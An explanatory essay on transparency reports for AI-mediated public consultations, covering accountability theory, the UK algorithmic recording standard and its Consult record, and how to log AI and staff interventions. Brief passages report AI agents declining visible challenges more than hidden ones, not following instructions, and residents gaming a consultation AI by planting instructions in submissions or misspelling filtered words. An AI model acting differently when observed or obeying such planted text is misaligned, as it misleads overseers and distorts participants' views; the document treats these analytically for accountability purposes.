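# Public transparency reports on AI-mediated processes: what they should contain and how they support accountability

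## What an AI-mediated process is, and what accountability requires

An AI-mediated process is a consultation, deliberation or decision in which an AI system acts between the people taking part and the result. The AI may moderate a discussion, sort comments by theme, summarise them, recommend some of them to other participants, or draft the text that goes to the decision-makers. The operator is the organisation that runs the process, usually a public authority but sometimes a charity or a company. Afterwards, the operator can publish a transparency report, a public account of how it ran one or more processes and what came of them. A full report covers what the AI did, what the staff did and why, and how the participants judged the process.

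In an ordinary public meeting, people can see most of what happens to their words. If the chair cuts someone off, the whole room notices. When an AI mediates the process, a resident submits a comment and some weeks later sees a summary that may or may not include it, but can't see how the summary was produced. A transparency report lets the operator show those steps. Whether showing them makes the operator accountable depends on what "accountable" means.

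### What the AI does in the middle

Governments turn to AI in public consultations largely because of the volume of responses. The French national consultation of 2019, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million submissions through its online platform. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and one that attracts 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. These figures come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a study by the OECD and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The study covers 50 cases from 22 countries, sorted into nine types of use. A Bertelsmann Stiftung policy brief with the same title and year gives the count for each type.

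| Type of use | Cases (of 50) | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | 15 | Groups comments by theme, summarises them, picks out unusual ones | Cambridge, UK, 2024: residents' comments on a neighbourhood design code |
| Virtual assistance | 9 | Answers questions about the process in ordinary language | Bogotá's chatbot "Chatico" |
| Translation | 8 | Translates contributions and background material | Conference on the Future of Europe, in 24 languages |
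| Facilitation | 4 | Shares out speaking time, encourages quiet people, looks for common ground | Chile, 2021: the facilitator "Alice", with 514 participants over three days |
| Moderation | 3 | Filters out spam and abuse | "TrollWall", on the Slovak president's social media accounts |
| Transcription | 3 | Turns speech into text | Lugano, 2019: about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles |
| Simulation | 3 | Produces images or models of possible outcomes | "FloodGen", which shows New Yorkers flood scenarios |
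| Participation architecture | 3 | Maps opinions across a large group | Finland, 2024: the platform Polis, with over 18,000 participants |
| Information development | 2 | Drafts texts and adapts them for different readers | Swindon, UK: easy-to-read versions of council documents |

Sense-making, virtual assistance and translation account for 32 of the 50 cases. These proportions are only a rough guide, because the cases were found through desk research and the OECD warns that the findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. The counts also add up to exactly 50, which suggests that each case was counted under only one use, although many of the tools do several jobs. For example, DeliberAIde, a tool used at a 2024 workshop of the EU's Committee of the Regions, could transcribe the discussion, summarise it, model its topics and draft the report. The count of three moderation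 cases is therefore best read as a minimum.

The nine types are also rather coarse for anyone trying to work out what happened to a comment. Sense-making includes grouping opinions, summarising them and making recommendations. In a 2021 experiment on Decide Madrid, the city's participation platform, researchers used language-processing software to suggest proposals that matched a participant's interests, group citizens by those interests, and summarise the comments under a proposal. The experiment reduced information overload, but the summaries needed more work. Bad recommendations can leave some proposals without readers, whereas a bad summary misstates what people wrote under a proposal. An operator who writes "we used AI for sense-making" has therefore disclosed very little. Drafting is scattered even more widely. The OECD places under facilitation both a tool that helps to prepare draft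 reports of community dialogues in Derry/Londonderry and the Habermas Machine, an experimental AI mediator.

AI mediates a process when it can change what other participants see or what the authority receives. Some of the uses in the table barely count as mediation. People look at a flood simulation before they form a view, and what they then write can reach the city unaltered. The same is true of a chatbot that tells a resident when the consultation closes. But Chatico also accepts residents' reports about corruption and urban management, and in that role it is an intermediary between residents and the authority.

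The possible harms the OECD lists include moderation that censors particular people or views, translation that works worse in some languages than in others, and drafted consensus statements that settle on a "central option" and leave out the disagreement. The British government's AI unit tested its own tool, Consult, on responses to a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The tool identified themes well and sped up the analysts' review, but it had trouble identifying themes that were missing. Outsiders also have difficulty spotting a missing theme, because nothing in the published summary points to it.

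WeVis, a Thai group that gathers public input on constitutional reform, chose not to let AI summarise its discussions because it believed summaries favour the majority and let minority views disappear. Instead, it uses AI to help people navigate everything that participants said, according to People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation*. Many operators with a million comments to get through will not feel able to do the same, but they still owe participants an explanation for choosing summaries.

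### An example, and the terms it needs

The following example and its round numbers are invented. A council wants to redraw its bus routes and consults 1,000 residents in 100 online groups of about ten. An AI moderates the groups and drafts the summary for the councillors. It intervenes 400 times, and 20 of those interventions hide a message from the rest of the group. Two members of staff can overrule the AI, and they reverse 6 of the 20.

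An intervention is any act, by the AI or by staff, that changes what participants see or say, what the record attributes to them, or the result. Hiding a message is an intervention, and so is a prompt that gets a quiet resident to speak, because the discussion would have gone differently without it. An override is a human decision that reverses or replaces an act of the AI, such as when a staff member restores a message the AI hid. The log is the time-ordered record of interventions and their inputs, and the operator draws the transparency report from it.

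A statement of reasons is a short published explanation of one intervention. It gives the rule that the AI or the staff applied, the facts they relied on, and who approved the intervention. Provenance is the traceable link from a phrase in the result to the contributions behind it. If the council's summary contains the phrase "residents of the northern estates want a later last bus", a reader can use provenance to check whether seven people asked for that or one person asked repeatedly.

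Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what actually produced the act it explains. Suppose the AI hides a message and gives "personal abuse" as the reason, when a swear word about a bus shelter triggered it. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and nobody could tell that from the explanation alone.

### Where transparency reports came from

The term "transparency report" comes from the internet industry. In 2010 Google began to publish counts of government requests for user data or content removal, and other companies followed. These early reports were largely about the conduct of governments. As attention moved to content moderation, the large platforms also began to report on their own decisions, and by 2018 they had begun to publish figures on the posts they removed under their own rules. That year a group of civil-society organisations and academics issued the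 Santa Clara Principles, which asked companies to publish the numbers of removals and suspensions, notify affected users and give them the reason, and offer them an appeal.

A council that reports on its own AI-moderated consultation is, like the platforms after this change, producing a self-report, in which the party being judged chooses, measures and publishes the facts. Those facts can still be true, but they are only the ones the council decided to count.

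Several other documents are easy to confuse with a transparency report. In a system card, a developer describes a model's test results, known weaknesses and safeguards. A resident could read the system card of the council's AI and learn nothing about what happened in group 37. An impact assessment is written before the process starts and sets out what might go wrong, so it cannot contain the six reversals. An entry in a public register of algorithms, such as those that British public bodies write under a national recording standard, is a standing description of a tool and its purpose. In an audit, someone other than the operator examines evidence beyond the published report. An auditor could check the count of 20 hidden messages against the council's log.

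### Accountability as a relationship

Mark Bovens complains in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that accountability is "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against". People use it to mean transparency, fairness, efficiency, good service or decent behaviour, and a word that broad is useless for checking whether anyone is accountable. Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, a relationship that lacks any of these parts is not accountability.

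In the bus consultation, the actor is the council, specifically the department that ran the consultation. Bovens allows the actor to be a person or an organisation, and there is no obvious way to extend this to the AI. A model can produce an explanation on request, but it has no obligation to give one, and a reprimand from a committee would have no effect on it.

An accountability forum is a specific body or public that can question the operator, judge its answers and attach consequences. Bovens's examples include a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court and an audit office. As courts show, the forum doesn't need to be the actor's boss. For the buses, it might be the committee of councillors that oversees transport, or a reporter on the local paper. The 1,000 residents could also serve if they have a way to ask questions and get replies, but "the general public", in the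 sense of whoever happens to open the PDF, does not qualify.

The duty to explain can be a legal one, but Bovens also accepts informal and self-imposed duties, such as voluntary audits, so operators can qualify even if no law requires them to publish. A self-imposed duty must still be binding, however. An actor that reports only when it suits it does not qualify, for example a council that publishes reports only on the consultations that went well. The account must also include information about procedures and outcomes and, especially where something failed, a justification. Bovens expressly excludes propaganda.

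Next, the forum must be able to question the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. The transport committee might ask why the AI hid a message about a dangerous crossing and why the report omits this. The forum then passes judgement, and may well approve.

Scholars disagree about the last element, the possibility of sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes possible sanctions in the definition because without them the actor is merely providing information and committing itself to nothing, though the forum need not ever impose them. He prefers the word "consequences", partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone and still get people redress, and partly because forums sometimes reward. Consequences range from fines to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television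 cameras. Someone other than the forum may deliver them, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. In a severe case, which the OECD cites as a warning, the Dutch government fell after a skewed algorithm led to 26,000 families being wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud. For a bus consultation, the realistic consequence is milder. The committee can refuse to adopt the new routes until the department has redone the summary, and Bovens counts the power to block or amend a decision as a consequence.

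Under Bovens's definition, a council also cannot claim to have been accountable to 1,000 people because it consulted them. He classes consultation as participation, since it feeds views into a decision before anyone takes it, while accountability comes afterwards. He admits that this distinction can be hard to draw in practice, and that it makes sense to hold people to account for what they did in a decision-making procedure. A transparency report on a consultation involves both, because the council has to justify how it handled other people's participation.

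In the later *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard for judging how public bodies behave, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold them to account. Both are valuable, since a conscientious operator with no oversight committee may behave better than a careless one with three. The mechanism is more useful for examining a report because an outsider can check whether each part of it exists.

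### Why publishing is not enough

Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability but not as accountability itself, because openness does not guarantee that any particular forum will look at what is disclosed. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox questions the widespread assumption that transparency generates accountability. He points out that transparency works through shame, so it may not affect people who feel none.

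He ends by distinguishing two kinds of transparency and two kinds of accountability. Transparency is opaque when an institution publishes material that does not reveal how it behaves in practice, and clear when the material is reliable and shows who did what. Accountability is soft when the institution only has to answer for its conduct, and hard when sanctions or remedies can follow as well. In the bus report, "AI supported a respectful conversation, with human oversight throughout" would be opaque, while "The AI hid 20 messages and staff restored 6" would be much clearer. However clear the report is, whether accountability is soft or hard depends on the committee's powers.

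Fox and Bovens differ slightly here, because Bovens would not call the soft version accountability at all. The difference matters less than it seems for someone writing a report, because a report can give a forum grounds to act but not the power to do so. In the later essay *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, Fox revisits the old belief that sunshine is the best disinfectant and looks for the missing links between disclosure and accountability. In the bus example, we can guess most of these links. Somebody has to read the report and understand it well enough to see a problem. That reader needs someone to ask, that person has to reply, and somebody with authority has to care about the reply.

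A report can help with the early links, which suggests that it should include an item only if that item lets a forum ask or settle a definite question. It is hard to think of a question from the transport committee that could be answered with the number of parameters in the council's model. Nor can a councillor use the total of 400 interventions, an average of four per group, until the council says what kinds of intervention they were.

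The 6 reversals out of 20 seem far more useful because they show that the staff sometimes overrule the AI. But the council also needs to publish how many messages the staff reviewed. If the two members of staff reviewed all 20, they agreed with the AI about the 14 that stayed hidden. If they reviewed only the 6 that residents complained about, they never agreed with it. The published figure would be the same in both cases, so the committee cannot tell which happened.

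## How the report describes the systems, the people and their powers

Most figures in a report, like the six reversals in the bus consultation, mean little without background facts, so the report should give those facts first. Some of these facts are about the process and would matter just as much in a consultation on paper, and the rest are about the AI.

### The process

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 residents say they want faster buses. That is surprisingly low if the council asked only whether they would like faster buses, but it is a strong result if they had to choose between a faster bus and a stop near their home. The report should print the question as residents saw it and name whoever wrote it, because a bus company that saves money by closing stops might well have chosen the second wording, or a more slanted one.

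The committee will also want to know if the bus company paid for the consultation, or if a software vendor supplied the AI free in the hope of a contract. It needs to know how the council found its 1,000 residents, because posters inside buses reach people who already take the bus, while letters to randomly chosen addresses also reach people who stopped taking it years ago. Many people who get a letter won't reply, so the report should give the number of invitations alongside the number of participants.

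The report should list what the AI could do without asking anyone and what it could only propose, because readers need this to interpret the figures. Twenty hidden messages seems modest if the AI could hide anything off-topic, but rather worrying if it could hide only threats. Similarly, "The AI did not alter any resident's wording" is no achievement if the software gave it no way to do so.

The report should give the staff's job titles and say what they could overrule and when. The two staff members could restore a hidden message, but the report should also say whether they could rewrite the AI's summary. Timing matters because if a message reappears after two days, the group has probably moved on and the power to restore it was of little use.

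Finally, the report should quote the council's original promise about how it would use the result. A promise to adopt the majority's choice is different from a promise to "take views into account". Operators may remember their promises as vaguer than they were, and the committee can't judge a council for ignoring the summary without knowing what it promised.

### The model and its settings

The technical entries are the model and its exact version, the vendor, the instructions, the settings, and the date of every change during the process. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) found that details like these can change an AI's behaviour a great deal, so they belong in the report even though many readers will skip them.

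The three Carnegie Mellon University researchers collected about 71,000 pairs, each made up of a forum post and a comment challenging it, from Reddit and a discussion site called Moltbook. They sampled nine communities, gave the exchanges to AI agents, and classified each response as a substantive reply, a brief acknowledgement, or no action. In each experiment they changed one part of the set-up and tried to keep the rest the same.

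Their cleanest comparison of versions is between two consecutive OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 took no action in 12.6% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 40.5%, a gap of 27.9 percentage points. The gap was only 3.3 points in a forum about building computers but 50.3 points in r/Showerthoughts, a forum for idle observations. An operator that tests a new version on one subject therefore can't assume it will behave the same way on another.

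The paper's more prominent example is weaker. Anthropic's command-line agent accepts the short name "opus", which points to the current version of the Claude Opus model, so two people using the name a month apart may be running different models. In the computer-building forum, the agent under this default name declined 32% of challenges, compared with 7% for a version the researchers had fixed. The 32% has a margin of error of 15 points either way, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the software and instructions around the model. The gap is therefore poor evidence about versions, but a good reason to record the surrounding software too.

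When the researchers kept the posts the same and changed only the community's name in the instructions, Claude's no-action rate ranged from 42.7% to 97.7%. A council that tells its AI which neighbourhood a group comes from should want to check for a similar effect. One Claude set-up also declined 51.3% of challenges marked as visible to other users, compared with 20.0% of those marked as hidden. All the proprietary models declined visible challenges more often than hidden ones, whereas the openly downloadable models did the opposite or showed no gap. The downloadable models were also far smaller, so size may explain part of that pattern.

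The name of a model is not enough to identify how a system behaves, and this is also true in a bus consultation. Zhang and colleagues recommend that an audit record name the version, the means of access, the instructions and the software that interprets the output. None of these percentages applies to a bus consultation, because the agents were deciding whether to answer a challenge, not hiding or summarising messages.

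Dates matter for the same reason. If the vendor switched versions after group 60, and the AI made 300 interventions in the first 60 groups and 100 in the last 40, the average would still be 4 per group, but the rate would have halved from 5 to 2.5. The later groups may just have been calmer, but unless the report gives the date of the switch, the committee has no reason to ask whether the new version caused the drop.

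### The British recording standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which first appeared in November 2021, is the British government's form for describing the algorithms that public bodies use. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), last updated in May 2025, has two tiers. Tier 1 is a one-sheet summary for the general public. Tier 2 has eight more sheets for journalists, researchers, campaign groups and other public bodies.

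The form has been mandatory for central government since February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the duty to arm's-length bodies, which are public agencies partly independent of a department, if they serve the public or routinely deal with it. Once a tool reaches the pilot stage, these organisations must complete a record for it if it interacts directly with the public or significantly influences a decision that affects the public.

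The policy lists a tool that summarises consultation submissions as an example within scope. It excludes occasional use of a general assistant, such as Microsoft Copilot, to summarise internal meetings. An official's pasting of 300 consultation responses into Copilot falls between the two examples, but the policy's emphasis on how a tool is used suggests that this should be in scope.

The bus council would have no duty to complete a record, because the standard is only a recommendation for local government. Some councils complete them anyway. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) mentions a record from Camden Council for software that identifies tenants falling behind on rent. DSIT's *Response* to a freedom-of-information request confirmed in 2024 that police forces are also exempt, though two police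 records had appeared by then.

Even for departments, the requirement to publish is less strict than "mandatory" suggests. A department that wants approval for certain high-risk digital spending has to explain how it is meeting the commitment to publish, but answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). The number of published records has still grown. There were 59 in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI site, reports 125.

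The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. Officials imagine that someone has requested a complete record of the tool under the Act. They publish what they would release and remove, or describe more generally, what they would redact. They should withhold the whole record only in the rare case where they could not confirm that the tool exists.

When officials leave out a field entirely, the policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" and a reason, so readers at least know where to ask. But the policy predicts that in most cases officials will give a less detailed answer instead, which needs no label. Readers then can't tell whether the official was being cautious or lazy. The central ATRS team reviews each record before publication. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for people filling in the form, the team checks for plain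 language and completed fields but does not vouch for the tool.

### The Consult record as a completed form

On 14 May 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a record for its consultation tool, Consult. The table follows the record's layout.

| Part of the form | What it asks for | What DSIT entered for Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: summary | Name, description, website, contact address | AI that extracts topics from responses and turns them into dashboards |
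| Tier 2: owner and responsibility | Organisation, team, senior responsible owner; any supplier, its role, procurement and data access | DSIT's Incubator for AI and its director; no external supplier |
| Description and rationale | How the tool works, scope, benefits, previous process, alternatives | A chain of prompts, replacing manual analysis that often took months; rejected an older topic-modelling tool that users found hard to understand and steer |
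| Decision-making process | Place in the process, information provided, scale of use, human review, training, appeals | First-stage analysis that civil servants review and can edit; a few test users; no appeals |
| Tool specification | Architecture, phase, maintenance, models | Six linked tasks; "Pre-deployment"; GPT-4o |
| Model specification | Name, version, task, input, output, architecture, performance, datasets and their purposes | GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud; an API version; tests against human labellers |
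| Data specification | Source, type, description, quantity, sensitive attributes, completeness, link, collection, cleaning, sharing, storage | Past consultations and synthetic responses; quantity "N/A" |
| Risks and impact assessments | Assessments completed, risks and mitigations | Bias, opaque models, specialist vocabulary, legal concerns |

The strongest part of the record is its description of how the tool works. Consult first adds context to the consultation question. It then classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing, identifies topics in batches of responses, merges similar topics, rewords them neutrally and matches them to individual responses. Any of these steps could change the result. For example, the first step has the AI work from an expanded question that respondents never saw, so a report on a particular consultation should print the expanded question next to the original.

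The version field is much less useful. It reads "2024-02-01 - API Version", which identifies the interface through which the government's software reaches the model. It can't identify a release of GPT-4o, because OpenAI launched that model only in May 2024. The record also leaves out the batch size and how random the model's word choices are. DSIT says it is "constantly iterating the tool" but gives no dated list of changes.

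DSIT answered "No" to external supplier involvement, although Consult runs OpenAI's model on Microsoft's cloud. This doesn't look like concealment, because the record names both companies elsewhere, and the answer may mean only that no contractor helped to build the tool. But the UK government guidance asks teams ideally to describe each layer of a supply chain, and a journalist who read only the ownership section would wrongly conclude that no external supplier was involved.

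The record's biggest problem is that it is out of date. In May 2026 it still described a tool in early development, with a limited number of test users. Yet Consult had already processed over 2,000 responses to the live Scottish consultation by the day DSIT published the record, according to the UK government's announcement that day, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. By October 2025 it had analysed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, according to Horton (2025) in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*.

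The UK government's roadmap for digital services now reports 38 live consultations across 10 departments. Departments that want to use Consult have to join a waiting list, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) page gives 2027 for the full rollout. The label "pre-deployment" is wrong from the point of view of a person whose response went through the tool, though it may make sense to a software team that has not finished its product. The guidance recommends reviewing records every few months, which would have been enough to fix the problem.

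The record partly covers two of the six items in the description of a process, the powers of the AI and who can overrule it. Consult proposes topics and assigns responses to them, and civil servants can edit any of its outputs. The record doesn't show who does this in a given consultation, or whether they read the original responses. In the press release, the UK government wrote that Consult would soon handle major consultations "without officials manually reviewing every response individually". This is among the most important facts about the human role, but it is missing from the record, which mentions only unresolved concerns about the need for all responses to be "appropriately read and considered".

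The appeals field has a similar gap. DSIT writes that there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions, and it leaves complaints about consultation responses to each department. But someone whose objection was sorted under the wrong topic has reason to complain about the sorting, whatever the minister later decided. To resolve that complaint, the department would need to know how to find the response and correct its label.

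The form has no fields for the other four items: the question and who framed it, how participants came to take part, who paid, and what the operator promised. DSIT therefore isn't to blame for omitting them. The standard allows one record per tool, so all 38 consultations share a single entry even though each had its own questions and respondents. An operator can reasonably link to such a record for facts about its software that stay the same from one process to the next, but it needs a separate page for each process.

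### What participants learn at the time

Participants also need some of this information during the process, while they can still decide how to respond to it. In research for the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence*, people who compared ways of disclosing AI use preferred the fullest, for example a note saying that AI had helped to draft a reply and that a human had fully checked it.

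In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The notice must come by the first interaction. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

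The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026. Pickles GmbH's *Transparency Disclosure Framework*, an unofficial compliance document, uses the same date. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so operators should check the date in the current text.

If the bus council were in the EU, residents would have to be told that their moderator was an AI. The summary would probably not need a label if a member of staff had reviewed it and the council took editorial responsibility for it. A tool like Consult, which sorts responses after people have sent them, does not obviously interact with anyone. Residents would not learn from these notices which version of the AI was running or what instructions it had.

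### Whether to publish the instructions

Operators have more reason to resist publishing the instructions than any other entry. British guidance recognises concerns that publication could help people game a system or expose trade secrets, and both apply to instructions.

The UK government guidance uses fraud detection as its example of gaming, where a fraudster who learns what triggers a warning can avoid it. This only partly applies to a consultation. If residents learn that the AI hides insults and therefore stop insulting people, the rule has worked. But residents who know the exact list of forbidden words can misspell them to avoid the filter. If the summary includes a theme only after 20 people mention it, a campaign group can recruit 20 people to do so. Someone might also write a submission that tells the AI to put their point first, which would be easier if they knew the exact wording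 of the AI's instructions.

These risks are real while the consultation is open, but most of them disappear when it closes, unless the council plans to reuse the same instructions next year. The same guidance also says that obscurity is a weak defence in cyber security, and that a tool endangered by the standard's disclosures very probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway.

Whether a text is a trade secret depends on who wrote it. A vendor may have spent years refining the instructions built into its product. The council's own paragraph about what counts as abuse is more like the rules of a public meeting, and it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from it. The UK government warns in its exemptions policy that applying the commercial exemption too broadly would undermine the standard. It expects companies that sell such tools to public bodies to accept this level of transparency,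 and tells those bodies to say so in the invitation to tender.

The standard asks only for a fairly general description of the technology, partly to protect intellectual property, so it gives little support to anyone demanding the full text. DSIT went further than the form requires with Consult, releasing the code of its analysis pipeline as ThemeFinder. A government unit that gives its tool away has less to lose from this than a private vendor, but the release shows that a public body can publish the code of a working system.

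The best argument for publishing an AI's instructions is how much they change its behavior. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude no policy, it took no action in 51.5% of cases. It took no action in 93.5% when told to decline everything, and in none when told always to engage. A committee that sees 20 hidden messages but not the instructions can't tell whether the AI went too far or did exactly what the council asked. A summary such as "The AI removes abusive content" won't settle this if the argument is about what the council meant by abuse. But the instructions aren't a reliable description of what happened either, since Claude didn't always follow even the simple order to decline everything.

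Publishing looks like the better default if the timing is right. The council should publish the rules of conduct before the discussion starts and the full text of its own instructions once the consultation closes. If it must withhold something, such as the number of mentions a theme needs to reach the summary, it should state in the report what the missing passage controls and why it was withheld. The council can then show that passage to an auditor.

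## The record of what the AI and the humans did

Because an AI doesn't always follow its instructions, the transport committee also needs to know what the AI did in group 37. The log contains that information if the council planned the log properly. If the software didn't record an event when it happened, nobody can record it after the consultation.

### What counts as an event

Every intervention gets an entry, but a good log also contains many events that changed nothing.

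When a staff member reads a hidden message and agrees with the AI, nothing changes, so a log of changes would not record the review. If every review gets an entry, including those that end in "no change", the committee can count the reviews and interpret the 6 reversals out of 20.

The same applies to messages that the AI checked and left alone. Suppose 1,000 residents write ten messages each, and the AI checks all 10,000 and hides 20. If the log contains only those 20, nobody can use it to look for abuse that the AI missed, or notice that an almost identical message stayed up in another group. Ten thousand short text entries need very little storage, so storage is not a good reason to log only a sample. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats manual or sample-only logging as a defect.

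Complaints, outages and changes of settings belong in the log too.

Typical software logs record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but not what the people involved did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is inadequate because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what. The paper proposes recording when authority passes from one party to another, when a person checks the AI's work, how people repair misunderstandings, and who is responsible for the final decision. It illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and a Canadian case in which a tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice. Two examples are too few to show how common these failures are, but they show that a log of the software alone can miss them.

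If the AI's acts in the bus consultation are recorded in a database and the staff's acts are in somebody's email, it's hard to put them in order. The committee would struggle to find out whether a staff member restored a message before or after the resident complained. Using one format for both also means that staff who hide a message themselves have to name a rule, just as the AI does.

### One hidden message in the log

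The invented entries below concern a message about a dangerous crossing. The AI hid it, the resident complained, and a staff member restored it later that evening.

| Field | The AI's entry | The staff member's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 2207 | 2261 |
| Time | 12 May, 19:42 | 12 May, 21:40 |
| Group | 37 | 37 |
| Actor | AI moderator | Moderator B, council staff |
| Input seen | Resident 368: "The idiot driving the number 9 nearly killed my son at the Mill Road crossing"; the five messages before it | The same six messages; entry 2207; the resident's complaint in entry 2214 |
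| Act | Hid the message from the group | Restored the message |
| Rule applied | Rule 4: no personal abuse | Rule 4 protects participants, and the driver is not one |
| Model version | Vendor's release 2.3, instructions version 3 | None |
| Confidence | 0.81 (the AI hides a message at 0.75 or above) | Not asked |
| Human reviewer | None before the act | Moderator B |
| Override | No | Yes, of entry 2207 |
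| Later reversal | None yet | None yet |

The input field has to contain everything the actor saw. An AI that sees a message without the earlier ones can easily mistake a joke between two neighbours for an insult, and the committee can only identify the cause if the entry shows that the earlier messages were missing. Moderator B's entry likewise has to include the AI's verdict, which she read before she decided, because someone who has just seen "personal abuse, 0.81" may be more inclined to agree.

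The 0.81 is a score the software produced. It doesn't mean the AI is right 81% of the time at that score, unless somebody has checked. The score is still worth recording, because if most overrides have scores just above 0.75, the council has probably set the threshold too low. The rule field has a similar weakness, because it records the rule the AI named, which may not be what triggered the act.

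Operators often fail to record who did the review. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that calls for logs to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. However, a company described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) set up a logging system that recorded which organisation was using the AI but not which person had checked its output. For the buses, the equivalent entry would read "reviewed by the council", and the committee couldn't find out whether one of the two staff members restores nearly everything and the other nearly nothing.

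The "later reversal" field couldn't be filled in at 19:42, because nobody knew then that the message would be restored at 21:40. It's better for the council to add a new entry that points back to the old one, as entry 2261 does, than to edit its own record after the event. The software can display the link in both directions. If Moderator B's manager hides the message again the next morning, that gets its own entry too.

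### What an AI moderator's acts look like live

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform has run discussions of this kind, though by video rather than in writing. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that over 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, normally in rooms of 8 to 15 with no human moderator. The chapter is the developers' own account and has not been peer reviewed, but it is unusually specific about what the system does and when.

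| What happens in the room | What the platform does |
|---|---|
| A speaker reaches 45 seconds | Ends the turn and gives the floor to the next person in the queue |
| Nobody speaks for 20 seconds | Sends everyone a written nudge to speak |
| One person stays silent, typically for 180 seconds | Nudges that person privately |
| The group has used 90%, and then 100%, of the time for a topic | Asks whether the group is ready to move on |
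| The group reaches 120% of the time | Moves the group on (at 100% for the last topic) |
| The transcript of someone's speech contains a listed word or gets a high toxicity score | Polls the others in the room, then passes a flag to a human supervisor |

Most of this "AI moderator" consists of timers and polls. The AI in the narrower sense transcribes the speech, estimates how toxic and relevant it is, and tracks which arguments the group has discussed. A council shouldn't use this distinction to decide what to log, because cutting someone off changes the discussion just as much whether a timer or a language model does it.

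Some nudges ask people what they think. Others include the argument that the group has discussed least. The organisers vet these arguments beforehand, but the nudges still steer what the group discusses as well as who takes part, so a log needs the text of each nudge. The platform also skips some nudges at random, which lets the researchers compare people who got a nudge with people who would have got one. They can only make this comparison if the log includes the skipped nudges.

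Administrators can follow all this on a Transcript page for each room, which combines participants' words and actions with audio links and "relevant administrative interventions". Recording these interventions is important because administrators have much stronger powers than the software. They can enter a room without participants seeing them, message someone privately, stop a person from speaking, block them permanently, or force the result of a poll on whether to move on. It's not clear from the chapter which of these count as relevant, or whether invisible visits are recorded, as they should be in a public consultation.

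A reporter from Democracy Technologies, an outlet that covers digital participation, watched the console during a forum on generative AI that Meta held on the platform in October 2023. The reporter could see full transcripts, a graphic of how long each person had spoken, and marks where the system had nudged someone. Many participants didn't realise that they could end their turn early, so the rooms spent a lot of time in silence. Some kept their cameras off and said nothing, despite repeated nudges. Readers given only a count of turns and nudges might not notice these problems.

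Even the number of people in the forum depends on how they are counted. Democracy Technologies reported over 800 participants, while Gelauff and colleagues list 1,602, which includes everyone the organisers assigned to at least one room. A log therefore needs written definitions, as well as a history of software changes. In 2026 the Stanford team replaced the outside service that scored toxicity with its own, so a change in the number of flags that year may reflect only the new scorer. The chapter comes with a dated history of such changes, which DSIT's record for Consult lacked.

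### Two designs for a log

Wajdi Zaghouani, a researcher at Northwestern University in Qatar, has proposed a log that starts from what participants contribute. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, gives each contribution a record with these fields:

- an anonymised identifier for the participant, and the participant's role
- the time and the round of discussion
- the full text
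- optional labels for the stance and the type of claim
- links to outside evidence
- tags for the emotions expressed
- markers for suspected spam or coordinated flooding

The log also includes snapshots of the map of themes, every draft statement with links to the contributions behind it, records of human review, and the final statement that participants endorsed. Participants can challenge a phrase that misrepresents them by submitting the phrase, the original contribution and an explanation of up to 100 words. The operator aims to resolve each challenge within four hours, and the log includes the whole exchange.

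This design lets software check some of the operator's promises. Because the log includes the time of each challenge and reply, a program can easily list the replies that took longer than four hours. Zaghouani proposes similar checks to confirm that every phrase in the result has at least one source and that it does not omit opinions held by small groups.

He calls the paper a framework and reports no results from using it, so nobody knows yet whether operators could keep such a log or whether participants would use the challenges. The schema also has a marker for suspected spam but lists no field for the rule behind it or the version of the model that applied it. The emotion tags seem not worth keeping for a bus consultation, since the council would be storing a machine's guess that resident 368 was angry, and the committee has no use for it.

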